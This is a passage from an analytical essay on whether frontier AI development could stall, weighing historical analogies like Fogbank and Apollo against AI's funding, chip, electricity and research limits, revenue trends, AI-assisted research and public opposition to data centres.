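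Engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material failed its final tests. The NNSA made the problem a top priority that September and failed again, as the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* recounts. A workable process took another year. Los Alamos scientists eventually discovered that modern methods were cleaning one of the ingredients too well, removing an impurity that the material needed. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so better records of what they believed they were doing might not have been enough.

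The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the audit showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. GAO found both. It reported that the NNSA had lost the knowledge, and also that the agency opened its new factory about a year late, failed to use the pilot plant as planned and waited too long to develop a substitute, mistakes that made the loss more expensive.

Relearning how to make Fogbank wasn't very expensive, though. The NNSA spent $69 million on it, about 3% of what it spent on extending the lives of warheads between 2003 and 2008, and delivered the first refurbished W76 a year late. It later told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. After a gap of about twenty years, a determined buyer with plenty of money could recover the skill. The long gap in Moon flights had much more to do with the lack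 of such a buyer than with forgotten engineering.

### How AI compares

| Feature | Crewed Moon flight | Concorde | Super Collider | US fusion after 1976 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | One government | Two governments, then two airlines | Mainly one government | One government, with separate programmes abroad | Several companies and their investors, in at least two countries |
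| Commercial revenue | None | Fares, which never repaid development | None | None | About $100 billion a year for the leading developers |
| Trend in unit cost | No clear fall in 50 years | Upkeep rose as the fleet aged | Estimate more than doubled | No working product to price | Falls fast for a given ability, though the largest training runs get dearer |
| Military value | Mostly prestige | Little | Almost none | Little for magnetic fusion, more for lasers | High, or so governments believe |
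| Where the knowledge is | Drawings survive, but many skills went | Documents, museum aircraft and military aviation | Much of it moved to CERN with the people | Working laboratories | Much of it in files, but with important skills in companies and chip factories |

AI looks least like the abandoned programmes in its funding. Suppose a technology's funders each have a 30% chance of giving up within a decade. With one funder, the technology has a 30% chance of losing all its support. With five who decide independently, the chance is

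$$0.3^5 \approx 0.2\%.$$

Real AI companies buy from the same chip designer, share some investors and watch each other's results, so their decisions aren't independent, and one bad year could frighten all of them at once. The 0.2% is therefore much too low. Even so, no single vote in Congress could end AI development the way one ended the Super Collider.

Military value probably protects AI less than the table suggests. Kennedy's government also thought it was racing a rival, and that race had a finishing line. If governments came to fund AI mainly to beat each other to a milestone such as AGI, they could lose interest once one of them got there or they all decided it was out of reach.

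Knowledge about AI also survives better. A stored copy of a trained model works as well as the original on any suitable computer, whereas someone with drawings of a Saturn V would still have to build the rocket. Developers also keep their code and records of past training runs. Files preserve less well the judgement needed to train the next model, such as how to tell early that a huge run is going wrong. At the 5% rate used above, about 60% of the people with such judgement would still be in the field after ten years, so a decade's pause would make development harder to resume but wouldn't end it.

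Chip factories are more vulnerable to losing skills. The chip manufacturer TSMC sent experienced workers from Taiwan to help start its factory in Arizona, even though it owned all the relevant documents. But phones and ordinary computers also need advanced chips, so TSMC's engineers would keep practising even if demand from AI collapsed. Forgotten skills are therefore unlikely to cause a stall in AI development, though they could prolong one.

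### What would make the analogy stronger?

Apollo and Concorde show that a working technology can stop advancing for decades with little or no legal prohibition. They are poor evidence that AI will do the same while it has many paying customers. They would be better evidence if each new frontier model cost much more than the last and customers wouldn't pay extra for what it could do. This would show up in developers' accounts before their benchmark results, as sales of older, cheaper models kept growing while budgets for the largest training runs shrank. If companies then asked governments to pay for those runs, frontier AI would start to depend on public money, as the Super Collider did before Congress cancelled it in 1993.

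The analogy would weaken if customers kept moving to the most capable models even when cheaper ones were good enough for most tasks. It would also weaken if newcomers kept catching up quickly, because a technology that many organisations can build is hard to abandon by accident. The evidence on newcomers is mixed. xAI, founded in 2023, came close to the leading developers within about two years, but it hired people who had already worked for them, which is how tacit knowledge normally spreads. DeepSeek is better evidence that published methods are enough to catch up, since most of its researchers trained in China and few could have learned the work in an American laboratory.

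## Could money, chips or power run out before AI can speed up its own development?

Unlike Apollo, frontier AI has paying customers, but their payments don't yet cover the next round of data centres. Developers and cloud companies borrow or raise the rest, and each round costs more than the last. The best current argument that AI could stall by itself starts from this funding gap. AI improves steadily only while developers keep multiplying the chips, electricity and researchers they use, and 80,000 Hours expects them to run into limits between about 2028 and 2032. If AI can't do much of its own research by then, progress will slow. Investors who had backed rapid progress might then stop investing, developers would cancel chip orders, and the slowdown could become a stall.

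There is good evidence that the limits are real. It is much less clear that running into them would stop progress for ten years.

### Why steady progress needs multiplying inputs

In the formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues used to compare models, the gain from raising training compute from $F_1$ to $F_2$ is

$$\Delta C = k \ln\left(\frac{F_2}{F_1}\right).$$

A developer's gain from adding data centres depends only on the ratio of the new total to the old one, so going from one to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. If a developer added one data centre a year, the eleventh would bring only about a seventh of the gain that the second did.

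Some of the recent growth also came from one-off shifts. TSMC used most of its advanced capacity for phone chips until recently, but AI chips now take about half of it, so their share can double only once more. Reinforcement learning was a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so developers could increase it much faster than their stock of chips grew. It now uses most of that compute, so it can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

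The largest training runs have more room to grow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it lasts. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year and capacity about 2.3-fold, so this share roughly doubles each year. At that pace, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five or six years. Developers would have to slow this growth well before then, since they also need chips to serve customers.

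### Can the cloud companies keep paying?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a total of up to $828 billion for five companies.

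These companies used to pay for such projects out of profits, but most no longer can. The four and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their businesses brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft earned enough to pay for its own projects, while the others raised money or used their reserves. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the same five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and end the year about $163 billion short of cash.

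Investors have become nervous about this. In mid-November the Nasdaq, an American stock index dominated by technology companies, fell 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, blames the way companies finance AI more than AI itself. Interest rates were rising, and Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public was testing how much investors would pay. There was also a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned and returned within weeks. A few days later the yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reached almost 18% (Reuters, *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*), and a company can't build much with new loans at that rate.

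Lenders can stop the growth in spending more easily than they can stop the spending. In the latest quarter, the five companies' operations still generated

$$230.4 - 31.8 = \$198.6 \text{ billion}.$$

Without borrowing, the companies could have paid for 86% of their spending with this cash, which is still almost twice what they spent a year earlier. In practice less was available, because they also need cash for things like dividends and debt payments. Some of the cash also comes from AI developers that are spending investors' money. The European Central Bank has warned about such circular links between AI companies and their suppliers, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Even so, the cloud companies could keep building for years after bond investors lost confidence in them.

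Spending growth may also slow without a crash. Croucher cites forecasts, quoted by the European Central Bank, that America's biggest technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. If that total covers 2026 to 2030, and the four largest spend about $730 billion in 2026 as they expect, it implies growth of only about 20% a year.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is the developer most exposed to a loss of confidence. It expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a five-year total of $840 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). It also plans to spend $856 billion on computing, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) puts its other spending at $262 billion. Investors would have to cover the difference:

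$$840 - 856 - 262 = -\$278 \text{ billion}.$$

Reaching $350 billion would take growth of about 77% a year, which is slower than in recent years. But if revenue grew by only 50% a year and spending stayed the same, five-year revenue would total about $475 billion and the gap would be about $640 billion.

The first signs are poor. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. Growth of 77% a year would have raised revenue by about 10% in those two months. The report attributes the shortfall largely to the weak reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI also cut the size of its latest funding round and accepted a lower valuation than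 it had wanted, though investors still valued it at $1.25 trillion.

Anthropic's accounts look much healthier. Computing cost it 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that it has promised to spend $900.9 billion on long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by 2030. Developers have to book much of this capacity years before they know what customers will want.

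| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Funds at last report | More than $130 billion | About $131 billion, before its share sale |
| Computing commitments | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030 |
| Cash flow | –$278 billion forecast for 2026–2030 | +$3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |

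OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes from Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue, funds and cash flow come from the blogger thezvi's commentary on its prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If OpenAI ran out of money, Oracle and Nvidia would lose a major customer, but Anthropic, Google and others could still hire its researchers and rent its chips. Losing one developer would set AI back much less than losing Congress's support set back the Super Collider.

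### Longer waits for bigger projects

Even with enough money, developers would have to wait longer for each increase in compute. In an analysis based on figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI argues that no investor will pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because a mistake would be ruinous. Investors would rather pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns and then decide on the next. But larger projects take longer to bring into use after the decision to invest, so investors also have to wait longer to see the results.

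| One developer's investment in compute | What it has to do | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years |
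| About $300 billion | Pay for a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

From the first row to the last, investment rises ten-thousandfold (four tenfold steps) and the lead time grows by four to five years. Epoch AI therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

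The later date is only a rough guess. Going from $15 billion to a trillion dollars takes less than two tenfold steps, so an extra year per step would by itself add less than two years. Epoch AI gets a delay of about five years because it assumes the delays accumulate, but it doesn't show the calculation. In its caveats, it also mentions an increase of eight months per step, or possibly only four, instead of a year.

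Developers have also been less cautious than the model assumes. Anthropic has signed contracts worth many times its yearly revenue without waiting to see what each stage earned. Some developers build faster than the table allows. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects typically take one to two years.

Still, OpenAI's own plans fit the later date better. It intends to spend $856 billion on computing by 2030. In 2025, its compute was worth slightly more than its annual spending on computing. If that ratio holds and half of the planned spending falls in 2030, its compute would then be worth about $500 billion, half of what the straight trend predicts. Delays are already having some effect too. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

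### Chips

More money is unlikely to end the chip shortage quickly. Once AI chips take up all of TSMC's most advanced production lines, AI chip production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories, each of which needs lithography machines from ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks that even with ASML working at full capacity, world chip production might grow by only about 20% a year from 2029. This figure relies largely on remarks that Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor research firm, made in an interview, although the AI Futures Project has a similar forecast.

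TSMC has spent $150 billion on factories and equipment in five years, less than Amazon plans to spend in 2026 alone. If AI earned trillions of dollars, TSMC and ASML could expand much faster than they have so far. But given Epoch AI's figures for lead times, if TSMC decided in early 2027 to build a factory, it would start producing chips in 2031 or 2032. A shortage around 2030 therefore looks hard to avoid if demand keeps growing at its present rate, even if greater investment later ends it.

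### Electricity

At current sales, AI chips would use 4% or more of American electricity by 2028, according to 80,000 Hours. Ten times as many chips would use 40% or more. Estimates for 2028 range from 3.5% to 8.4%, the figure implied by a report from RAND, a research institute.

Chips also get more efficient, so computing capacity can grow faster than demand for power. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year but AI's total electricity use to grow only 1.6-fold. If AI's use in the US grew at that rate from 4% in 2028, it would reach about 10% in 2030. That would still require many new power stations, and large ones in the US have usually taken two to six years to build.

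Electricity is a weaker limit than chips. It is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price and outbid most other users. They could also buy their own gas turbines or build where power is plentiful. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) reports that power shortages have already made construction slower and more expensive, but developers are still building. Local opposition to data centres could hinder developers more than the cost of fuel.

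### Researchers and data

The number of machine learning papers has doubled about every two years. 80,000 Hours suggests that the workforce advancing AI may need to double every one to three years to keep discoveries coming at a constant rate. MIRI's draft treaty counted about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. Starting from there, the workforce after ten years would be

$$5{,}000 \times 2^{10/3} \approx 50{,}000 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 5{,}000 \times 2^{10} \approx 5 \text{ million},$$

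depending on whether it doubled every three years or every year. The first number is less than the attendance at the main AI conferences. The second is absurd, since most of those people would have to be good enough to make new discoveries. 80,000 Hours expects growth to begin slowing in the early 2030s.

Data is a smaller problem than it seemed in 2024. High-quality text written by people is becoming scarce, but a model can attempt 100,000 math problems, and developers can train the next model on the correct solutions. This works best when a computer can check the answers. For business strategy or writing, another model has to grade the attempts, which takes more computing power and gives less reliable results.

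### A slowdown with numbers

Suppose chips become the main limit. If factories produce 20% more chips each year and each chip does 30% more work, the compute available grows by a factor of

$$1.2 \times 1.3 = 1.56 \text{ a year}.$$

At present it grows about threefold a year, so it rises ninefold in two years. At the lower rate, a ninefold rise takes

$$\frac{\ln 9}{\ln 1.56} \approx 4.9 \text{ years}.$$

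This is why 80,000 Hours expects two years' worth of progress to take as long as five years if only compute slows. A shortage of money could have a similar effect, because if spending grew by 20% a year, it would buy about 20% more chips each year.

Ho and colleagues' formula gives another way to check the estimate. They found that $k$ is about 0.168 and that better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year. With training compute growing fourfold, the total is

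$$0.168 \ln 4 + 0.3 \approx 0.53 \text{ points a year}.$$

If training compute grew by a factor of only 1.56, the total would be about 0.37 points, and two years' progress would take just under three years. But researchers need compute to find better methods. If progress in methods slowed in the same proportion as the contribution from compute, two years' progress would take a little over six years. This rough calculation is close to the five to seven years that 80,000 Hours gives, using a different method, for a sharp slowdown in both compute and the research workforce.

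None of these results is close to stagnation. If compute grew 1.56-fold a year, it would still rise about 85-fold in ten years, roughly as much as it would in four years at the present rate. People who follow AI closely would notice the slowdown, and investors certainly would, but the models would keep improving.

### What would bring AI to a standstill?

A financial crash is the most obvious way AI development could stall, because expectations are high and the sums invested are enormous. The nearest precedent is the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which ended with many network builders going bankrupt. Croucher points out that demand eventually caught up and the networks were used. AI chips would probably lose their value faster than buried cables, so a developer who bought a bankrupt data centre five years later might find little worth using. But a crash would also make chips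 cheap for a while, and the surviving companies could train large models on them.

80,000 Hours thinks an economic crisis could delay larger training runs by several years. For a crash to cause a decade of stagnation, investors would have to stay away long after the bankruptcies were over. So far, their fears have been short-lived. According to Investing News Network, AI stocks fell sharply several times in 2026 and usually recovered quickly. For example, chip stocks fell worldwide in September after Amodei called for slower development, and recovered within about a week.

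A war over Taiwan would do more lasting damage, since it would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 25% chance that China would invade before 2030. AI would not stop at once, because developers would still have their chips. Suppose chips last five years and the computing capacity produced each year has been three times the year before's. Most of the existing stock is then nearly new. If production stopped completely, the remaining capacity would be:

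| Years without new chips | Share of capacity left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 5 | None |

80,000 Hours thinks a huge effort to build American chip factories could restore some supply within a couple of years. Epoch AI's lead times suggest a new factory would take four or five years, which would be only just in time. Researchers could also keep improving their methods on the old chips, and governments might spend much more on AI in response to a war. A war could plausibly freeze the size of the largest training runs for five years or longer, but AI would stagnate only if researchers also stopped finding better methods.

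AI could also stall with plenty of money and chips if extra compute stopped making models more useful and companies ran out of tasks to automate. Free or cheap models would then catch up with the best ones, and the leading developers would lose the profits that pay for research. The stall could sustain itself, because nobody would have a reason to pay for a larger training run. Good evidence that this had started would be several developers in a row failing to sell much better models at higher prices. Disappointment with one OpenAI model isn't enough, since OpenAI's rivals were growing at the same time.

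These causes are more likely to halt AI development for good if they occur together. A crash during a period of high returns would probably attract new investors within a few years, and a chip shortage would raise prices, which would pay for new factories. But if returns had already fallen when a crash came, there might be nobody willing to invest again.

### Customers keep paying more

Revenue is the best evidence against a stall, because winning customers is harder than scoring well on benchmarks. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading developers' combined revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Its existing customers were spending about nine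 times as much as they had a year before.

If revenue only tripled each year from its present $100 billion, it would reach about $8 trillion in 2030, enough to pay for any data centre now planned. Two more years at the same rate would take it to about $73 trillion, more than half of the world's output in 2025, so revenue growth has to slow within a few years. It is unclear how large AI companies will be by then.

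Revenue growth may already be slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year, but thezvi calls this disappointing by Anthropic's standards. OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat in October and November. Big customers don't seem ready to leave, though. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. They answered before the market fell, so repeating the survey in 2027 would be more informative.

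### The wall of 2024

AI was still improving in late 2024, when many people were saying it had hit a "wall". OpenAI had already taught a model called o1 to reason step by step. It scored about 70% on a set of hard science questions, roughly as well as people with PhDs in the subjects, whereas GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. In December, OpenAI claimed that o1's successor, o3, had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. o1 had solved almost none of them.

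Optimists also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would solve 32% of the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, AI had already reached the top of the scale, even on the hardest tier.

Todd argues that this was more than luck, because researchers can tell when a method is yielding less and look for another while they still have money and chips. He says new sources of progress have appeared every year or two, and more fundamental ones, such as the transformer, about every ten years. Given this record, the limits of any single method are a poor reason to expect stagnation. But the record is short and comes entirely from a period of rapidly growing budgets, so it is weak evidence of how often new methods would appear if budgets stopped growing.

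### Can AI replace the missing researchers?

If AI could do AI research, developers would no longer depend on finding more talented people. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company treats "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of its strategy and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

Both leading developers report rapid progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI says its best internal model can do the work of a human intern. Anthropic's models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In surveys, employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The companies chose these measures and collected the data themselves, and Anthropic published some of the figures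 while trying to sell shares.

The measures also count code, which is only part of research. If coding takes up a share $s$ of a researcher's time and AI makes it $x$ times as fast, the researcher's whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/x}.$$

If coding is half of a researcher's job, making it four times as fast makes the researcher 1.6 times as productive. Making it 45 times as fast raises that to 1.96, and even infinitely fast coding would only double the researcher's output. Outside estimates are closer to these numbers than to 45. The AI Futures Project thinks AI tools have made coders at AI companies about twice as productive. After seeing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Some of that doubling may be due to extra chips or staff.

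A doubling is a large effect, but it doesn't mean that AI can sustain its own progress. Suppose one improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement $f$ times as large, which produces another, and so on. The total is

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f} \quad \text{if } f < 1.$$

With $f$ at 0.5, AI's help doubles the value of each human discovery, but progress still depends on people. At 0.9, it multiplies that value by ten. At 1 or above, AI could keep improving itself until it hit some other limit. We can't work out $f$ from either company's figures. Staff could write far more code every month while $f$ stayed well below 1, especially if each discovery were harder than the last.

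AIs doing research would need computing power to think and to run experiments, so they could make up for a shortage of human researchers more easily than for a shortage of chips. They might find ways to use existing chips more efficiently, but they couldn't quickly increase the supply of ASML's chipmaking machines. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI could make coding 20 times as productive in 2028 if the present trend continues, and its modelling suggests that this would noticeably speed up AI progress. If that happened on time, AI would start speeding up its own development before the worst of the chip shortage. After a delay of three or four years, developers would have much less compute to spare for AI's help.

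### How likely is a stall?

Todd's very rough estimate is a 40% chance that AI will have transformative effects within the next few years and a 30% chance that this will take until the early or mid-2030s. The remaining 30% covers all other outcomes, including a "long" scenario in which AI automates many well-defined tasks but the world otherwise looks fairly normal for decades. He assumes no major pause, and says his numbers can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day.

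His remaining 30% covers slower development as well as a standstill, and in the long scenario AI still gets much better at the tasks it already does well. On his numbers, the chance of a decade in which capabilities barely improve must therefore be well below 30%.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds no single compelling reason why training compute couldn't keep growing at its present rate until 2030, which would make the largest training runs about a thousand times bigger than when the report was written. In its lead-time analysis, Epoch AI expects investment in compute to slow soon. The two views are at least partly compatible, because developers can keep enlarging training runs for a year or two by giving them a larger share of their chips. *AI in 2030* also lists investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

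Many fund managers expect spending cuts much earlier. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% thought at least one of the largest cloud companies would announce a cut in capital spending within six months, according to PYMNTS. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more. A single cut would be little evidence of what will happen in the long run, and the managers answered in a month when many of them were selling technology shares.

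Funding may be most at risk around 2028, when OpenAI expected to exhaust the $122 billion it raised in March and when 80,000 Hours thinks growth in compute could begin to slow. OpenAI has raised more since, but it would still be asking investors for very large sums just as each improvement was taking longer. Investors will have a reason to pay if AI is doing much of the research by then.

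## Could AI lose the confidence of funders, scientists or the public?

Investors will keep funding AI only while they believe it can deliver what developers promise (credibility), and developers can keep building it only while the public lets them (social licence). A technology can lose one without losing the other. Machine translation lost its credibility in the 1960s although hardly anyone objected to it, whereas Germans turned against nuclear reactors that worked.

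A loss of credibility would reduce AI companies' income. Customers would cancel contracts, investors would refuse to fund the next data centre, and young researchers would choose another subject. A loss of social licence could hurt even a company with strong sales. Councils would refuse it permits, neighbours would sue it, candidates would win elections by promising restrictions, and talented people might not want to work there.

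### More code, but not much more software

Programming is one of AI's most successful uses, but it also provides some of the best evidence that AI delivers less than it seems to. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured coding activity by counting commits, the batches of changes that developers save. Tools that complete a programmer's code raised activity by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

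Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI tools started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software than those without. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app stores but no increase in total usage.

They attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. A standard formula shows what such a low number means. If $M$ is the machine's contribution, $H$ is the human one and both matter equally, output is

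$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}M^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where the exponent comes from $1 - 1/0.25 = -3$. Suppose both contributions start at 1 and AI raises $M$ to 2.8, an increase of 180%. Output then rises by only 24%, and even an infinite $M$ would raise it by just 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the result is close to the 30% that the researchers observed. It suggests that faster coding alone would now add very little, and that the next large gain would come when AI took over some of the remaining human work.

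Flat app usage is weaker evidence that AI has disappointed than it looks. People have limited time for apps, so a good new one may take users from an old one. Many companies also write software that never goes to an app store.

An earlier study found a much smaller effect. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise code that AI had written. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. Experienced programmers got nearly all the benefit. The two studies measured different things, so we can't treat the difference between 3.6% and 180% as a trend.

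Companies report something similar. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Agents may not save much money, or competing firms may all adopt them and pass the savings on to customers, in which case AI could be very useful without making its users more profitable. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations or show whether firms that already reported an effect now see a larger one.

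These results are very different from what ALPAC found in 1966, when correcting machine translations cost more than hiring human translators. Customers are getting some value from AI, and their total spending on it has been growing several-fold a year. A loss of credibility would be more likely if they started cancelling contracts after a year or two of use.

### Flawed tests and checked proofs

Other scientists have good reasons to distrust some claims about AI. In February, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability, and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The audit also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty checks that rejected correct answers.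 OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so this is not the error rate for the whole test. If the other problems were all sound, about 16% of the test would be faulty:

$$\frac{0.594 \times 138}{500} \approx 16\%.$$

Models score too high when they have seen the answers and too low when the test rejects correct answers. Bad benchmarks therefore make AI's abilities uncertain, but they don't show that AI is worse than its developers say.

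Mathematics provides a better check, because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, many with such proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). It warned that the others could contain errors. The verified proofs are much harder to dismiss than the staged demonstrations of early AI.

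AI's record in open-ended research is less convincing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In September, Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A few more disputes like this could make scientists doubt sound results too.

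The best-known sceptics now mostly object to claims about where AI is heading. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that GPT-6 Astra was AGI (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*). Both could be right even if today's models solve open problems and save programmers time.

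This matters more to investors than to customers. Someone who pays for a coding tool doesn't need it to become generally intelligent, but someone who buys OpenAI's shares at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars may be counting on it. If LeCun's view became common among investors, they could stop funding the largest training runs even while existing products kept selling. Funders might instead support his preferred methods, which would redirect AI research rather than end it.

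### What the public objects to

The public has become much more hostile, at least towards data centres. In August 2025, 42% of Americans opposed having one nearby and 43% were in favour, according to a survey by the climate news company Heatmap, described in *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show*. By August 2026, 75% were opposed, and the share strongly opposed had risen from 24% to 61%.

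Other polls also found that most people are opposed, though their questions differ. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup's first poll on the subject. The other results below come from the article on new surveys and three TechRadar reports: *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), *Most Americans now oppose data centers in some way* (2026) and *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

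| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | US adults | An AI data centre in their local area | About 70% opposed, 48% strongly |
| Pew, around mid-year | More than 10,500 adults | Whether they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their area | About 60% not comfortable |
| Heatmap, August | 2,045 registered voters | A data centre near their community | 75% opposed |
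| New York Times and Siena, September | 1,503 likely voters | "support or oppose the construction of data centers to support artificial intelligence" in the US | 61% opposed, 34% in favour |
| Fox News | 1,003 people from a national voter file | "favor or oppose the building of a data center in your area" for AI | 70% opposed, 30% in favour |

The New York Times question is the most informative of these because it covers the whole country. Many people object to a power station or prison near their home but still want one built somewhere. 61% of respondents opposed building AI data centres anywhere in the United States, although only 38% wanted a total ban.

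Opposition to the buildings is not quite the same as opposition to AI. According to TechRadar, the biggest worries in that poll were water and the environment (32%), followed by the effect on local communities and resources (21%). Only 18% named a general distrust or dislike of AI. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reports growing concern about AI's effect on the environment.

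Many people do dislike AI itself, though. In the Fox News poll, 60% of those aged 18 to 29 had an unfavourable view of it. This could eventually make recruitment harder, since AI companies will hire their next researchers from that age group. But people who tell a pollster they dislike AI may still accept a very well-paid job in it, and there is no sign yet that the companies are running short of applicants.

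### Votes, permits and the Texas pause

Opponents of data centres are well organised. Data Center Watch, a research group, had counted 843 opposition groups by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). On one weekend in July, people held 142 protests in 42 states.

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected data centre development. But National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) points out that many of the measures apply only above a certain size or for a limited time, and that state law often protects projects already approved. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned only data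 centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while five banned them outright.

The effect on other races is less clear. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". A national poll found that more than half of voters considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Yet most voters gave the issue a low priority in the September poll by the New York Times and Siena. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

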